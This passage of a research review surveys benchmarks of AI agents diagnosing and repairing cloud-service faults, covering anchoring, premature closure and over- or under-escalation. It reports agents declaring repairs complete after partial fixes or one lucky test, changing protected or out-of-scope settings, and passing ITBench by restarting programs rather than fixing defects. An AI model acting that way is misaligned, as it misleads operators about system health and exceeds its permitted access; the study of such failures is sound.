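A weak model could have the same effect as a hard fault. Llama 3.2 anchored more than most models and was almost always wrong, but it might have been just as wrong if it had considered more alternatives. The failures also tend to occur together, with about five in the average trajectory, so it is hard to say what any one contributed.

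Models had to give three hypotheses in each run. A run counted as correct if any of the three was right, and as having certain failures if any of the three showed them. As a result, runs with either of two failures, blaming the component that shows the symptom or relying on weak evidence, were correct more often. The researchers noticed that models often padded the list with poor second and third guesses after a good first one. The scoring may have the opposite effect for anchoring, because an agent whose three hypotheses are all versions of one idea has fewer chances of being right.

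Anchoring is a useful sign that an investigation may be failing, but the study does not show that preventing it would lead to the right diagnosis. A stronger test would compare repeated runs of the same model on the same fault. The study also used models released in 2024 and 2025, which are much weaker than those in later studies.

### Why extra steps often did not help

The agents in this study had little to gain from investigating in steps. Working in steps should have an advantage over a single pass because the agent can use each result to choose its next query, but here the tools supplied hardly any new evidence. Every run began with the full list of alerts, and the single-pass model also had the full map. The tools could help an agent find its way through this information, but each extra step was also another chance to make a mistake.

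The smallest models failed in most runs of the plan-first version (87.3% for the smaller Qwen model and 77.3% for Llama 3.2), for example by reaching the limit on steps. In the ReAct loop, the smaller Qwen model explored the map in only 23.4% of runs, so it often had to guess how a fault had spread.

There were exceptions where ReAct or plan-first runs did better than single-pass runs. On MicroSS, Llama 3.3 proposed at least one path that existed on the map in 61% of single-pass runs, 73% of ReAct runs and 78% of plan-first runs. On Online Boutique, the smaller Qwen model included the right component among its three hypotheses in 19% of single-pass runs and 33% of ReAct runs.

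When the researchers withheld alerts based on traces, accuracy often improved, by up to about 7 points for identifying the component and fault type together. They noticed that the models focused on the calls between services described in these alerts and overlooked other connections, such as two programs sharing a machine. But withholding metrics usually lowered accuracy in locating the fault by 7 to 15 points.

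Step-by-step investigation looks much better when the agent has to find the evidence itself. *Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared nine agent frameworks, the software that organizes a model's steps and gives it tools. All nine used the same model, Qwen3.5-Plus, on 500 recorded faults from a ticket-booking test system. Three let the agent keep querying the telemetry and change direction as results came in, and they named a correct service in 78 to 80% of cases. The other six were more restrictive and did so in 43 to 65%.

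Two of the weaker frameworks commit early by design. One, which scored 47%, accepts an answer as soon as the agent can give one. The other, which scored 48%, fixes its hypotheses at the start and tests only the most credible. These results are consistent with early commitment being harmful, but the frameworks also differed in data access and computation.

*EviRCA* (2026) argues that letting a model explore raw telemetry freely is costly and unstable. In the system it describes, ordinary software extracts the evidence and the model reasons about it once. This position is compatible with the case for free exploration if a single pass works well when the software has extracted the decisive fact, and exploration is needed when it has not.

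### Stopping at the first anomaly

OpenRCA, an earlier benchmark, contains 335 failures and about 68 gigabytes of telemetry. In *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?*, Kim, Park and colleagues ran its standard agent on every failure with five models, for 1,675 runs in total. A run counted as fully correct only if the agent got every requested element right, such as the component, the time and the reason. The share of fully correct runs ranged from 3.9% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 12.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

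In 39.9% of runs, the agent treated the first anomaly it found as the root cause and traced the problem no further, which is close to a direct count of premature closure. The agent skipped a relevant component or measurement in 63.9% of runs and accepted a finding without checking it against another source in 18.6%. The most common problem was misreading the data, which occurred in 71.2% of runs. Claude Code, a coding agent, made the initial classifications, and the researchers verified them all.

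Nearly all the runs failed, so these figures include too few successes to compare with the failures. Graber and colleagues' study of diagnostic errors has the same weakness.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the framework is the main bottleneck, because all five models had similar problems. But they tested only one framework, and the models might share the same weaknesses. Lu and colleagues varied both the framework and the model, and both affected accuracy. Accuracy ranged from 43% to 80% across frameworks running the same model, and replacing Qwen3.5-Plus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 within one framework raised it from 79% to 90%.

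Lu and colleagues also examined all 154 wrong diagnoses that these two models made in one of the better frameworks. Two researchers coded each diagnosis independently and assigned exactly the same set of failures in 93.5% of cases. Lu and colleagues use "anchor lock" to mean keeping an early hypothesis despite later evidence against it. This definition is stricter than Riddell and colleagues' definition of anchoring because it requires the agent to have seen contrary evidence.

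| Failure | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (50 wrong runs) | Qwen3.5-Plus (104 wrong runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Kept an early hypothesis despite contrary evidence | 28.0% | 34.6% |
| Trusted the most conspicuous anomaly | 42.0% | 32.7% |
| Did not compare with data from before the failure | 26.0% | 51.9% |
| Did not test a claimed link between two services | 54.0% | 68.3% |
| Confused the calling service with the one it called | 86.0% | 61.5% |

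Anchor lock occurred in about a third of the wrong diagnoses, but wrong diagnoses were a small share of all runs. It contributed to failure in 14 of 500 runs (3%) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 36 of 500 (7%) for Qwen3.5-Plus. Other mistakes were more common, and many failed runs contained several mistakes. For example, an agent that misreads which service called which may follow the evidence and still blame the wrong service.

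Agents also ran more rounds of queries when they were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 38 rounds when wrong and 31 when right, while Qwen3.5-Plus averaged 51 and 43. Agents that failed tended to drift towards unaffected services or repeat shallow queries. This looks more like thematic vagabonding (jumping between explanations) than stopping too soon. Harder faults may both take more rounds and lead to more wrong diagnoses, so the extra rounds need not have caused the failures.

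A long investigation can still be narrow. Qwen3.5-Plus kept returning to logs and traces, and it checked a particular component's resources, such as memory, in only 16.6% of its investigations, compared with 82.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On faults involving resources, Qwen3.5-Plus was 75% accurate and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 94%.

Lu and colleagues also compared wrong and correct diagnoses on 57 incidents from another test system, using six frameworks and two models. Wrong runs contained an average of 3.29 of the listed failures, against 0.71 for correct runs. Anchor lock was among the failures more common in wrong runs. The coders had information about the true cause, which could have introduced hindsight bias. They reduced that risk by specifying what evidence an investigator should look for with each type of fault.

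### Right answers with missing evidence

An agent can also name the right cause without having established it. *OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for detecting this. It has 500 cases, each labelled with the root cause and the steps by which the fault spread. The researchers knew which fault had been injected, so they could trace its effects forward and verify each step, which is easier than working backwards from the symptoms.

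Across 11 models, agents named at least one correct service in 76.0% of cases on average. This is a lenient test, because an agent can pass it while also naming services that weren't causes. Agents named the exact set of causes in only 20.7% of cases. They named a correct service and connected it to the symptom by a verified path in 61.5% of cases, so roughly one in five of the agents' successes on the lenient test lacked a sound explanation.

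An agent that identifies the faulty service but gives the wrong path from it to the symptom may have guessed the service. It may also have found good evidence about the service and then described the path carelessly. To distinguish these cases, researchers need to know which facts the agent retrieved.

*Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) contains 754 recorded cases. The researchers injected faults into Online Boutique and the ticket-booking system, confirmed that each fault had taken effect, then ran the diagnostic tools in advance and stored their outputs. Cases average 599 stored outputs for Online Boutique and 1,708 for the ticket-booking system. An agent uses the same tools and receives the stored outputs, so every agent investigates an identical incident but chooses its own queries.

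For each case, the researchers listed the facts needed to confirm the diagnosis, allowing for different ways of finding them. Suppose a service receives no traffic because it is set to select programs with the wrong label. A complete investigation must establish that the service has matched no programs, which label it selects, and which label the programs have.

The table shows results for seven of the 11 models, each working in a ReAct loop of up to 20 steps. A diagnosis is correct if it names both the component and the type of fault. Evidence is complete if the agent retrieved all the necessary facts, whether or not its diagnosis was correct.

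| Model | Online Boutique: correct | Online Boutique: complete evidence | Ticket booking: correct | Ticket booking: complete evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 78% | 65% | 53% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 73% | 57% | 63% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 72% | 64% | 56% | 42% |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 39% | 68% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67% | 62% | 58% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66% | 64% | 62% | 15% |
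| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 19% | 26% | 26% |

GPT-5 was correct with incomplete evidence in 33.1% of the Online Boutique cases and 29.4% of the ticket-booking cases, nearly half of its correct diagnoses. In one investigation, an agent found that a shipping service had no programs attached and was looking for programs labeled "shipping_service". It correctly reported a mismatch but never looked up the programs' real label, "shippingservice". In another, an agent saw response times jump from 2 milliseconds to 4 seconds and correctly blamed a delay in the program's code, but it never opened the code, which contained an instruction to wait three seconds.

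To check whether their list of necessary facts was too strict, the researchers audited 100 correct diagnoses from three models that had incomplete evidence. In 73, the agent had stopped at a suggestive log message or event without checking what had caused it. In 22, the evidence could not rule out other causes. In the remaining five, the agent had confirmed the cause by a valid route that was not on the list.

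The 22 ambiguous cases are clear examples of premature closure. The 73 cases are harder to judge. If a certain log message almost always means a certain fault, another query would rarely change the diagnosis, so stopping may be sensible. An engineer about to repair the system would still need to know which setting was wrong, but the agents did not have to repair anything.

The test also made guessing easier by giving agents a list of the possible components and types of fault, much like the answer options in a medical exam. Agents submitted only a diagnosis, without the evidence for it, so an agent with a good guess had little reason to keep investigating.

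Smaller models more often had the opposite problem of retrieving all the necessary facts but giving the wrong diagnosis. Qwen3-14B did this in 21.7% of Online Boutique cases, compared with 3.9% for GPT-5. Qwen3-8B took almost 16 steps on average, but 45% of its queries repeated earlier ones. GPT-5 took fewer than six steps and repeated almost no queries. Telling Qwen3-8B to investigate for longer would therefore be poor advice, even if it helped GPT-5.

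When an agent stops depends on its framework as well as its model. Wang and colleagues ran GLM-5.1 in several frameworks, allowing up to 50 queries in each. On the ticket-booking system, the model retrieved complete evidence in 38% of cases in the ReAct loop and 81% in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Its accuracy rose much less, from 55% to 67%. Because the model was the same, much of a model's apparent tendency to stop early may come from the software around it.

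Coding agents also reach right answers by unsound methods. *DataTrace* (2026) cites a study, AgentLens, in which 0.5% to 23.2% of successful software fixes, depending on the model, came from chaotic or unverified work. The models ranked differently by success than by the quality of their work.

### Reports that leave out the cause

Sometimes the available evidence is not enough to identify the cause. For *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) collected 950 public reports of incidents at Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian. They removed sentences that revealed the cause or the repair, then asked eight models to predict both from a summary of what remained. The models could not run queries, so this tests what they conclude from an incident report alone.

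The researchers manually judged 375 predicted causes from GPT-4.1 and two open models and found 26.4% correct. Only seven of the 99 correct predictions were precise, and most of the others lacked details. The models declined to name a cause in only 16 of the 375 cases, although being asked for a prediction may have encouraged them to guess.

Automatic scoring hid most of these errors. The benchmark's main measure of similarity in meaning gave all eight models, including the newer GPT-5.2, average scores between 77 and 82 out of 100 for their top-ranked predictions. In one incident, customers could not attach files to support requests because of a change to a load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers. One model's diagnosis was an unspecified problem with the "backend service, API, or database" that handled uploads. This was wrong but scored well because it repeated the symptom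 in words similar to those of the official explanation. A diagnosis that only restates the symptom, like the one in Roy and colleagues' sample trajectory, can therefore score well.

### What a recording cannot test

An agent working from a recording cannot learn by acting, which the developers in Sruthi and colleagues' study often did. The recording contains only what happened when nobody intervened, so the agent must settle a question with queries or leave it open.

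A wrong conclusion also does no harm in a recorded incident, so these studies, like the medical experiments, provide almost no evidence about over-escalation. Delay is harmless too, because no customers are waiting, so an agent that skips an easy query cannot justify it by the need to restore service quickly, as it sometimes could in a real outage.

Recorded cases are also tidier than real ones. Wang and colleagues dropped 46 of 800 planned faults because those faults did not produce stable or diagnosable symptoms, and they kept a case only if the recording contained everything needed to confirm the cause. Each case in Cloud-OpsBench and in Riddell and colleagues' study had a single fault. An agent can do well on such cases without having to recognize that the evidence is insufficient or that there are two faults.

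Gaps in a recording can mislead an agent. If it asks Cloud-OpsBench for something the researchers did not store, it receives an error or an empty result. Lu and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had treated silence or missing data as a sign of health in 30% of its wrong diagnoses, and Qwen3.5-Plus in 44%. Such an agent might rule out a faulty component because nobody had recorded the relevant data. Agents can also create misleading evidence by mistake. In some investigations, an agent tested a connection on the wrong port and treated the resulting failure as a symptom of the incident.

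Live test systems such as SREGym let agents act and then deal with the effects of their actions. However, comparisons between runs are less exact because the same injected fault can be more severe, last longer or affect more services in one run than in another.

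## Agents diagnosing and repairing running systems

In a live test, researchers break a working copy of an online service and let an agent investigate and repair it while simulated customers keep using it. The agent's changes take effect, so the agent can learn from its repairs and researchers can see what a wrong repair does. Most of these tests run on Kubernetes, software that runs a service's programs across a group of machines, restarts them when they crash and applies new settings.

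### Diagnosis with distractors added

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) contains 90 live problems, with faults that range from a wrong network port to a failing disk. It can also add noise as a distractor, in the form of brief disturbances that clear up without help, such as an unrelated program crashing and restarting. In the noisy version, two disturbances begin every five minutes and each lasts two minutes.

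An agent has 30 minutes to submit a written diagnosis and then a signal that it has finished its repair. It is never told whether its diagnosis was right. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scores the diagnosis by answering nine yes-or-no questions, three each on where the fault is, what kind of fault it is and what it affects. A diagnosis needs seven "yes" answers to count as correct. In a sample of 100 diagnoses, these verdicts matched a human expert's 95% of the time. For the repair, ordinary software checks that the fault is gone and the system is healthy.

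Clark and colleagues tested two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, and a specialist agent, Stratus, which can undo its own failed repairs. Each agent attempted every problem three times without noise and three times with it. The table gives the percentage of successful runs, first without noise and then with it.

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful mitigation | Both in the same run |
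|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6 → 62.6 | 75.6 → 76.3 | 60.7 → 53.7 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 63.7 → 61.9 | 53.3 → 45.9 |
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5 → 51.5 | 78.5 → 61.1 | 54.8 → 39.6 |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4 → 38.1 | 40.4 → 41.9 | 27.4 → 26.7 |

Every agent's diagnosis rate was lower with noise, by about ten percentage points for three of the four. The problems were otherwise the same, so the noise is the likely reason. Kimi K2.5's drop was only six runs out of 270 and could be chance. Results for smaller sets of problems are even less reliable. On the 13 problems with new kinds of failure, for example, Claude Code diagnosed more runs correctly with noise (20 of 39) than without it (15 of 39).

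The drop is not evidence that noise made agents stop sooner, because three of the four took longer to reach a diagnosis when there was noise (Claude Code's average rose from 293 to 314 seconds). The medical students in Al Essa and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, read faster when a distractor came first. Norman's objection to that experiment also applies here, because even an agent that weighed the evidence correctly would sometimes blame the extra anomaly.

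### Settling on the first plausible anomaly

Clark and colleagues read the agents' trajectories and concluded that all the agents were "greedy", meaning that they treated the first plausible anomaly as the failure they had to explain. In several cases an agent found evidence of the real cause but disregarded it because it was unrelated to the anomaly the agent was pursuing.

In one problem, the front end of an online shop lacked a setting it needed to send requests. Neither Stratus nor Claude Code inspected the front end in any run. Stratus noticed that another program had a low memory limit, called this the root cause and raised the limit, which did not fix the failure. Claude Code blamed the software that collects request traces. Both agents showed premature closure, because they stopped searching once they had found something that looked wrong.

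In another problem, the researchers set an invalid password on a database called Valkey, which crashed a program that could no longer log in to it. Agents often blamed the program's low memory limit, even though they had seen a basic network check reach the database while the program's own connection failed. That evidence fits a rejected password much better than a memory shortage. In one run, the agent mentioned the command that sets the password several times as a possible cause but still settled on memory. This looks like a failure to update. Kubernetes records when it stops a program for exceeding its memory limit, so a single query could have tested the memory theory.

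These cases show that capable agents behave this way, but not how often. Clark and colleagues did not count greedy diagnoses or compare correct runs with incorrect ones, and they knew the true fault when they read the trajectories. They say that agents "always" take the first plausible anomaly. If this is true of Claude Code, that anomaly was usually the correct one in runs without noise, because Claude Code was right in 73% of them. The same rule may fail in a busy system, where more things look wrong at any moment.

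### Causes the agents never considered

Some wrong diagnoses had less to do with distractors. In one problem, a faulty disk returned occasional errors when programs read files from it, and the databases on that machine crashed with the message "read: input/output error". Stratus, Claude Code and Codex made a total of nine attempts at this problem without noise. No diagnosis earned more than two of the nine possible points, and none identified the kind of fault. The agents blamed dropped connections, heavy traffic or an application that handled errors badly, and none suggested examining the disk.

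Clark and colleagues attribute this to the models' weak understanding of how hardware affects software. That is plausible, but they did not separately test whether the models know what a disk read error usually means. Either way, the agents resemble the doctors in the Swiss hospital study, who had never considered the correct diagnosis in most of the cases they got wrong.

The researchers also created metastable failures, which continue after the event that triggered them has ended. In one, programs wait only 50 milliseconds for an answer and retry up to 30 times. A short burst of extra work slows the system, so every request times out and the programs send it again. The retries keep the system overloaded after the burst ends.

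Each metastable problem combined a bad setting, such as a retry setting, with a CPU or memory limit that produced no errors of its own. Agents reliably found the bad setting in traces and configuration files but almost never found the limit. Codex found it once, but then dismissed the bad setting as a side effect. No agent explained how the two interacted.

The most elaborate wrong diagnosis came when a bad setting made programs spend too much time clearing unused memory. The agent never looked at that setting. It saw a gap of about 300 milliseconds between the front end and a service that answered in microseconds, and concluded that a network rule was adding 150 milliseconds in each direction. This theory matched the one measurement it was based on, but no such rule existed, and looking for it would have refuted the theory.

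Agents did much worse on these new kinds of failure than on problems from older tests. Without noise, Claude Code both diagnosed and repaired the failure in 61% of runs on the older problems and 28% on the new ones. For Codex, the rates were 58% and 15%.

### Repairs that succeed without a correct diagnosis

The agents in SREGym showed little sign of the simplest form of over-escalation, which is restarting things before investigating. On average, they ran 19 to 28 read-only commands before they first changed anything. The test encourages this because it requires a diagnosis as well as a repair. An agent can also run many queries and still miss the decisive one, as happened when no agent looked at the shop's front end.

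After a correct diagnosis, agents repaired the system in 68 to 89% of runs, depending on the agent and whether there was noise. After a wrong diagnosis, they still repaired it in 22 to 62% of runs. Clark and colleagues describe two ways agents repaired a system they had misdiagnosed.

In the first case, the agent recognized a symptom and applied a repair that often works for it, without understanding the cause. This can be good practice, as it is with generic mitigations. In the second case, the agent tried a repair, saw that the failure persisted and formed a new hypothesis. The failed repair served as a test, much like the restarts that developers in Sruthi and colleagues' study used to rule out a suspected cause. Without noise, Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one.

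The second way requires enough time. With noise, the same agent averaged only 1.6 attempts after a wrong diagnosis, and its success rate in those runs fell from 62% to 44%. It often ran out of time, which may explain both changes.

An agent can also succeed after a wrong diagnosis because the test is flawed. ITBench, an earlier set of live problems, counts a failure as mitigated when its alert clears. Clark and colleagues report that an agent could "solve" 8 of ITBench's 18 mitigation problems by restarting programs one after another, without repairing the underlying defect. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) explain in *STRATUS* that the tool that injected the fault did not recognize a program after it had restarted, so the fault disappeared. The paper's agent, Stratus, solved nine of the 18 problems, eight of them by this method.

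An agent that restarts everything would look skilled on such a test, although many real faults, such as wrong settings and broken hardware, remain after a restart. SREGym avoids this flaw by checking whether the fault itself is gone. But it checks only the system's final state, so a drastic repair earns the same credit as a careful one. Its results therefore cannot show how often agents use more drastic repairs than necessary.

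### Undoing a failed repair

Stratus makes its repairs reversible in case they are wrong. Before it changes anything, it records the state of the system and calculates a severity score, a weighted sum of active alerts, broken service targets and unhealthy machines. It then runs a repair of up to 20 commands and calculates the score again. If the system has crashed or the score has risen, Stratus undoes the whole repair.

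In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the severity starts at 15, and the agent stops a program, installs a faulty version and restarts it. The severity climbs to 24 and then 30, so Stratus restores the original state, returning the severity to 15. In another example, moving programs off a bad machine raises the severity from 12 to 18 before lowering it to 9. Stratus keeps that repair because it compares only the starting and final severity.

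Stratus records each change it makes and the previous state of whatever it changed, so it can undo a repair by reversing the changes in order, starting with the latest. It refuses actions it cannot reverse, or replaces them with reversible ones. For example, if the model issues a command to delete a file, Stratus moves the file to a backup location instead. Only one agent at a time may change the system, so undoing one repair does not interfere with another.

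Chen and colleagues measured the benefit on 13 repair problems from AIOpsLab, another live test, using GPT-4o. Stratus solved two problems when it could try only one repair. It solved three when it could try again without undoing its earlier attempts, and nine when it undid each failed attempt first. Thirteen problems are too few for a precise estimate, but the difference between three and nine suggests that failed repairs often leave a system harder to fix. The extra attempts increased the average run time from 73 seconds to 812.

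Undo reduces the harm of a mistaken repair, which lowers the treatment threshold, so an agent can reasonably act on weaker evidence. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this protection is limited for data inside applications and for effects outside the system. Restoring a setting does not bring back a customer's lost order or the memory that a restart erased. The rule also keeps a useless change if severity stays the same.

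Being able to undo changes does not improve an agent's diagnosis. On 26 AIOpsLab problems that required identifying the root cause, Stratus, which can undo its changes, was right 35% of the time with GPT-4o, slightly less often than a simpler agent using the same model.

### Interventions outside the affected services

In SREGym and ITBench, the agent faces one failure at a time and is told that something is wrong. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) leaves an agent in charge of a running system for about 90 minutes. The researchers inject around 60 faults in the first hour, at an increasing rate, so that about six are active at a time and as many as 11 at the peak. Some faults arrive as ordinary software updates that pass their automated tests. Each fault lasts 4 to 12 minutes before the researchers' software removes it. The agent runs every two minutes. Each time, it reads the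 alert history and has 110 seconds to investigate, report and act.

For each fault, an agent gets a third of the credit for grouping the right alerts together, another third if it then names the right service and cause, and the final third if it then repairs the fault in time. Keep-agent, which uses fixed rules to group the alerts and a model to diagnose them, scored highest, with 41.3 out of 100. A fixed table of responses with no language model scored 33.5, higher than every agent except Keep-agent.

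Tian and colleagues define a measure of intervention risk:

risk = (out-of-scope actions + forbidden attempts) / (executed actions + forbidden attempts)

An action is out of scope if its target is not among the services the incident could have affected. Forbidden operations include deleting the entire test system and reading protected passwords. In the paper's worked example, an agent carries out ten actions, two of them out of scope, and attempts one forbidden operation. Its risk is 3/11, or 0.27.

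No agent attempted anything forbidden. The highest risk score was 0.349, for a ReAct agent using GPT-5.6 Luna, so about a third of its actions were out of scope. The same agent scored 0.217 with Kimi K2.5, and several others scored zero.

This is the most direct measure of misplaced action in these studies, but it covers only part of over-escalation because it doesn't account for how drastic or early an action was. Restarting a critical database counts as harmless if the database is in scope, even when the agent has little reason to suspect it. The measure can also be too strict. Of the ReAct agent's 46 actions with Kimi K2.5, 44 hit a service with an active fault, which suggests that for some "out-of-scope" actions, the agent chose a faulty service but cited the wrong incident.

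The numbers also come from few runs, one per agent on each of three applications. When Tian and colleagues repeated the ReAct agent's run on one application with two other sequences of faults, its risk across the three runs was 0.136, 0.593 and 0.250. Differences between agents could easily be smaller than that variation.

### Comparing an agent with no agent

Tian and colleagues measure an agent's net effect on users by estimating how many requests failed or took longer than 2.5 seconds during a run, then dividing by the same figure from a run in which nobody intervened. A result of 125% means that users had 25% more failed or slow requests than they would have had with no agent.

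| Agent | Kimi K2.5: risk | Kimi K2.5: bad requests | GPT-5.6 Luna: risk | GPT-5.6 Luna: bad requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAG (one plan per round from retrieved telemetry) | 0.015 | 150.5% | 0.000 | 93.5% |
| Codex | 0.171 | 131.7% | 0.104 | 85.6% |
| OpsMem (a diagnosis method with simple repairs added) | 0.200 | 124.3% | 0.000 | 77.4% |
| Claude Code | 0.000 | 103.1% | 0.000 | 80.7% |
| ORBIT (keeps its own record of incidents) | no actions | 92.8% | no actions | 98.6% |
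| Keep-agent | 0.014 | 92.1% | 0.000 | 84.5% |
| ReAct | 0.217 | 86.9% | 0.349 | 100.8% |

With Kimi K2.5, five of the nine agents left users worse off than no agent would have, while with GPT-5.6 Luna only one did, and only slightly. The measure is too unstable to support the conclusion that Kimi K2.5 makes harmful changes and GPT-5.6 Luna helps. ORBIT changed nothing in any run, so its results should have been 100%, but they were 92.8% and 98.6%. OpsMem took only five actions in its three runs with Kimi K2.5, and its result was 124.3%. With GPT-5.6 Luna it had the best result of all, although it repaired no faults.

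A few actions can do a lot of harm or relieve symptoms without a repair, so these results may partly reflect real effects. But the comparison relies on a single recording of each system without an agent, and live systems vary from run to run. The evidence of real harm is strongest for RAG, which had the worst result and took 68 actions, nearly half of them on services with no active fault. Its risk score was still almost zero, so a low risk score does not guarantee that users are safe.

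### Acting too little

SRE-Marathon also shows the opposite of over-escalation, with agents writing far more reports but not taking more action as faults accumulated. The ReAct agent with Kimi K2.5 went from about 4 reporting calls per round to 36, while its read-only queries rose only from 9 to 14. In the final ten minutes, only two of the agents using that model still averaged at least one attempted action per round.

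Keep-agent correctly located 34% of faults without acting on them, even though the right response was sometimes as simple as undoing a release. In one run, however, it found that a checkout service was running a faulty version and rolled it back about three minutes after the fault began, and the service recovered. Claude Code diagnosed the same kind of fault in another application but first tried two ineffective configuration changes and a patch that the system rejected. It finally rolled back the release two minutes before the fault ended anyway, which was too late for the repair to take effect.

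No agent repaired more than 2.4% of faults in these long runs. When there were only five faults, each lasting until the end of the run, the ReAct agent repaired half of them. It repaired 18% when there were ten and 0.6% when there were about 60. The shorter runs differed in other ways too, such as how long the agent had to repair each fault, so the number of faults may not explain the whole difference.

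Much of this inaction is more likely due to a lack of time than to excessive caution. The agents had less than two minutes per round and earned credit for reports, and both models were inexpensive. When agents did act, they usually chose a service that was faulty but applied a remedy that did not fix it. An agent can thus be too slow to act on a good diagnosis and still choose the wrong remedy.

### Newer models and the decision to stop

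*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models on 20 live repair tasks, in 3,000 trials. The agent has an hour and declares when it has finished. The researchers then keep traffic running for three minutes to see whether the service is healthy, and restart the service or trigger the fault again to see whether the repair lasts. They also check that the agent changed only what the task permitted. GPT-6 Astra passed 59% of its trials, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54% and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 44%.

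Fu and colleagues did not score diagnoses, but the agents' actions show a form of premature closure. Twelve tasks contained more than one fault. In 595 trials of these tasks, the agent made only part of the necessary repair, and in 549 of those trials it declared the job complete. Only 15 of the 595 passed. Declaring the job complete after a partial repair resembles the search satisfying in Prakash and colleagues' simulated emergencies.

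In 448 failed trials, the agent changed a setting outside the permitted list. In 261 of the 439 such trials with detailed records, the agent changed a different part of the system from the one with the fault, and in 51 it changed protected database settings. This is the largest count of overly broad action in any of these tests. But the agents could not see the checks, so some may have crossed a limit they did not know about.

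Agents carried out every necessary repair action in 1,638 trials but passed only 59% of them. In about half of the 672 failures, the agent stopped before the service had recovered, for instance while a backlog of work was still clearing. In nearly all the others, it broke a safety rule. In 38 trials, for example, the agent corrected the number of database connections and then raised it above the allowed maximum.

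After a complete repair, agents that made no further changes passed 70% of trials, compared with 53% for those that kept making changes. Part of this difference may arise because agents keep working when they see that something is still wrong, so Fu and colleagues compared trials of the same task. In 11 of the 12 tasks with enough data, agents that declared success within two minutes of their last correct action did better than those that waited five minutes or more, by 20 points on average. Differences between models could still contribute, but the result is a reason not to simply tell agents to keep working longer.

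In a separate experiment, Fu and colleagues altered one task so that the database fault returned about once a second, which made a lasting repair impossible. In 11 of 17 trials, the agent reported that it had solved the problem after running a single test that happened to succeed before the fault came back. Repeating the test a few seconds later would have exposed the mistake.

Across eight models, the average pass rate rose only from 39% at the lowest reasoning setting to 44% at the highest, a difference that could be chance, while the average price of a trial more than doubled. Artificial Analysis (2026) found no reliable benefit from longer investigations in ITBench-AA, a version of ITBench that uses recorded incidents. GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns and scored about 46%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns and scored 30%. The models differ in many other ways, so this does not prove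 that longer investigations lower scores.

Fu and colleagues also cite three 2026 studies that suggest a gap between diagnosing a fault and repairing it safely. In R2Act, 40 to 62% of correctly diagnosed incidents still received an invalid recovery action. In a study by Ji and colleagues, coding agents given incomplete instructions exceeded the limits of their task in 56 to 68% of runs. In DBA-Bench, human database administrators safely repaired 93% of the problems, and the best automated system repaired 18%.

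The newer models differ in whether they tend to act too much or too little. In Incident-Arena, 32% of GPT-6 Astra's failures came from never declaring the job finished and 9% from changing something outside the permitted list. For Grok 4.7, the shares were 7% and 31%. Telling the models to be more cautious might help Grok 4.7 but leave GPT-6 Astra with even less time to finish.

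## Reports from production use

Researchers can count failures in live tests because they choose the faults and know the causes. Companies that use diagnostic agents on their own services deal with real incidents but mostly publish anecdotes about them. Three of the most detailed accounts come from engineers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, and at Amazon, which sells the coding agent Kiro. Because each company is describing its own product, the failures it admits deserve more weight than the successes it reports.

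### A fraud pattern and a lost cache

Alex Palcuie works on the team that keeps Claude running, and often asks Claude about an incident before opening a dashboard. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk at QCon London in March 2026, Palcuie described a success and a repeated failure.

On New Year's Eve, one of Anthropic's models began returning server errors, and Palcuie asked Claude to investigate. Within seconds it found an unhandled error in the code that processes images. That explained the failures, but Claude kept querying. The code had been live for weeks without trouble, and each failing request contained exactly 22 images. About 200 accounts were sending such requests, all starting that night. They belonged to a group of roughly 4,000 accounts with similar email addresses, and the other 3,800 had never sent a request. Claude told Palcuie to stop looking at the errors because this was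 fraud.

Palcuie would have reported a bug and not called the team that handles account abuse. The first explanation was correct but incomplete, so an agent that stopped there could have passed many diagnosis tests while missing the more serious problem. Claude did have help from Palcuie's written instructions on how a request travels through the system and from a company-wide file listing where to find the data.

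The failure involved the key-value cache, where a model's servers save intermediate results for text they have already processed. Suppose a user sends a message of 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) in a conversation that already contains 10,000. With the cache, the servers process only the new tokens, but if they have lost it, they must process all 10,200, which is 51 times as many.

When many conversations lose their cache at once, the servers run out of computing power and start returning errors. On Palcuie's graph of such an incident, requests roughly double when the errors appear, and both later fall together. Claude concluded every time that demand had risen and recommended more servers, and Palcuie corrected it six or seven times.

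A real surge in demand could produce the same graph, so the graph does little to separate the two explanations. The agent could tell them apart by comparing how much new text users sent with how much text the servers processed. A surge would raise both, but a lost cache would raise only the amount processed. The share of requests whose earlier text was still in the cache would also help if the agent checked when that share began to fall, because heavy traffic can also push entries out of a cache. Adding servers would be a poor test because it might relieve the overload in either case.

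Claude may not have been anchoring. Palcuie asked it to explain a graph, and does not say that Claude saw and dismissed evidence of a cache fault. A note in Claude's standing instructions fixed the problem for this kind of incident, which suggests that Claude had lacked knowledge of the system. Palcuie does not find the fix reassuring, and expects Claude to confuse correlation with causation in the next 99 situations that nobody has written a note about. Palcuie adds that new colleagues would immediately believe the capacity explanation.

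Another of Palcuie's complaints is closer to premature closure. When engineers ask what changed just before an incident, Claude may report that it has found the root cause when it has found only three possible causes. In an interview for QCon London (2026), Palcuie described a language model as sometimes faster than the engineer and sometimes like "an overconfident junior".

### Agents that investigate while people decide

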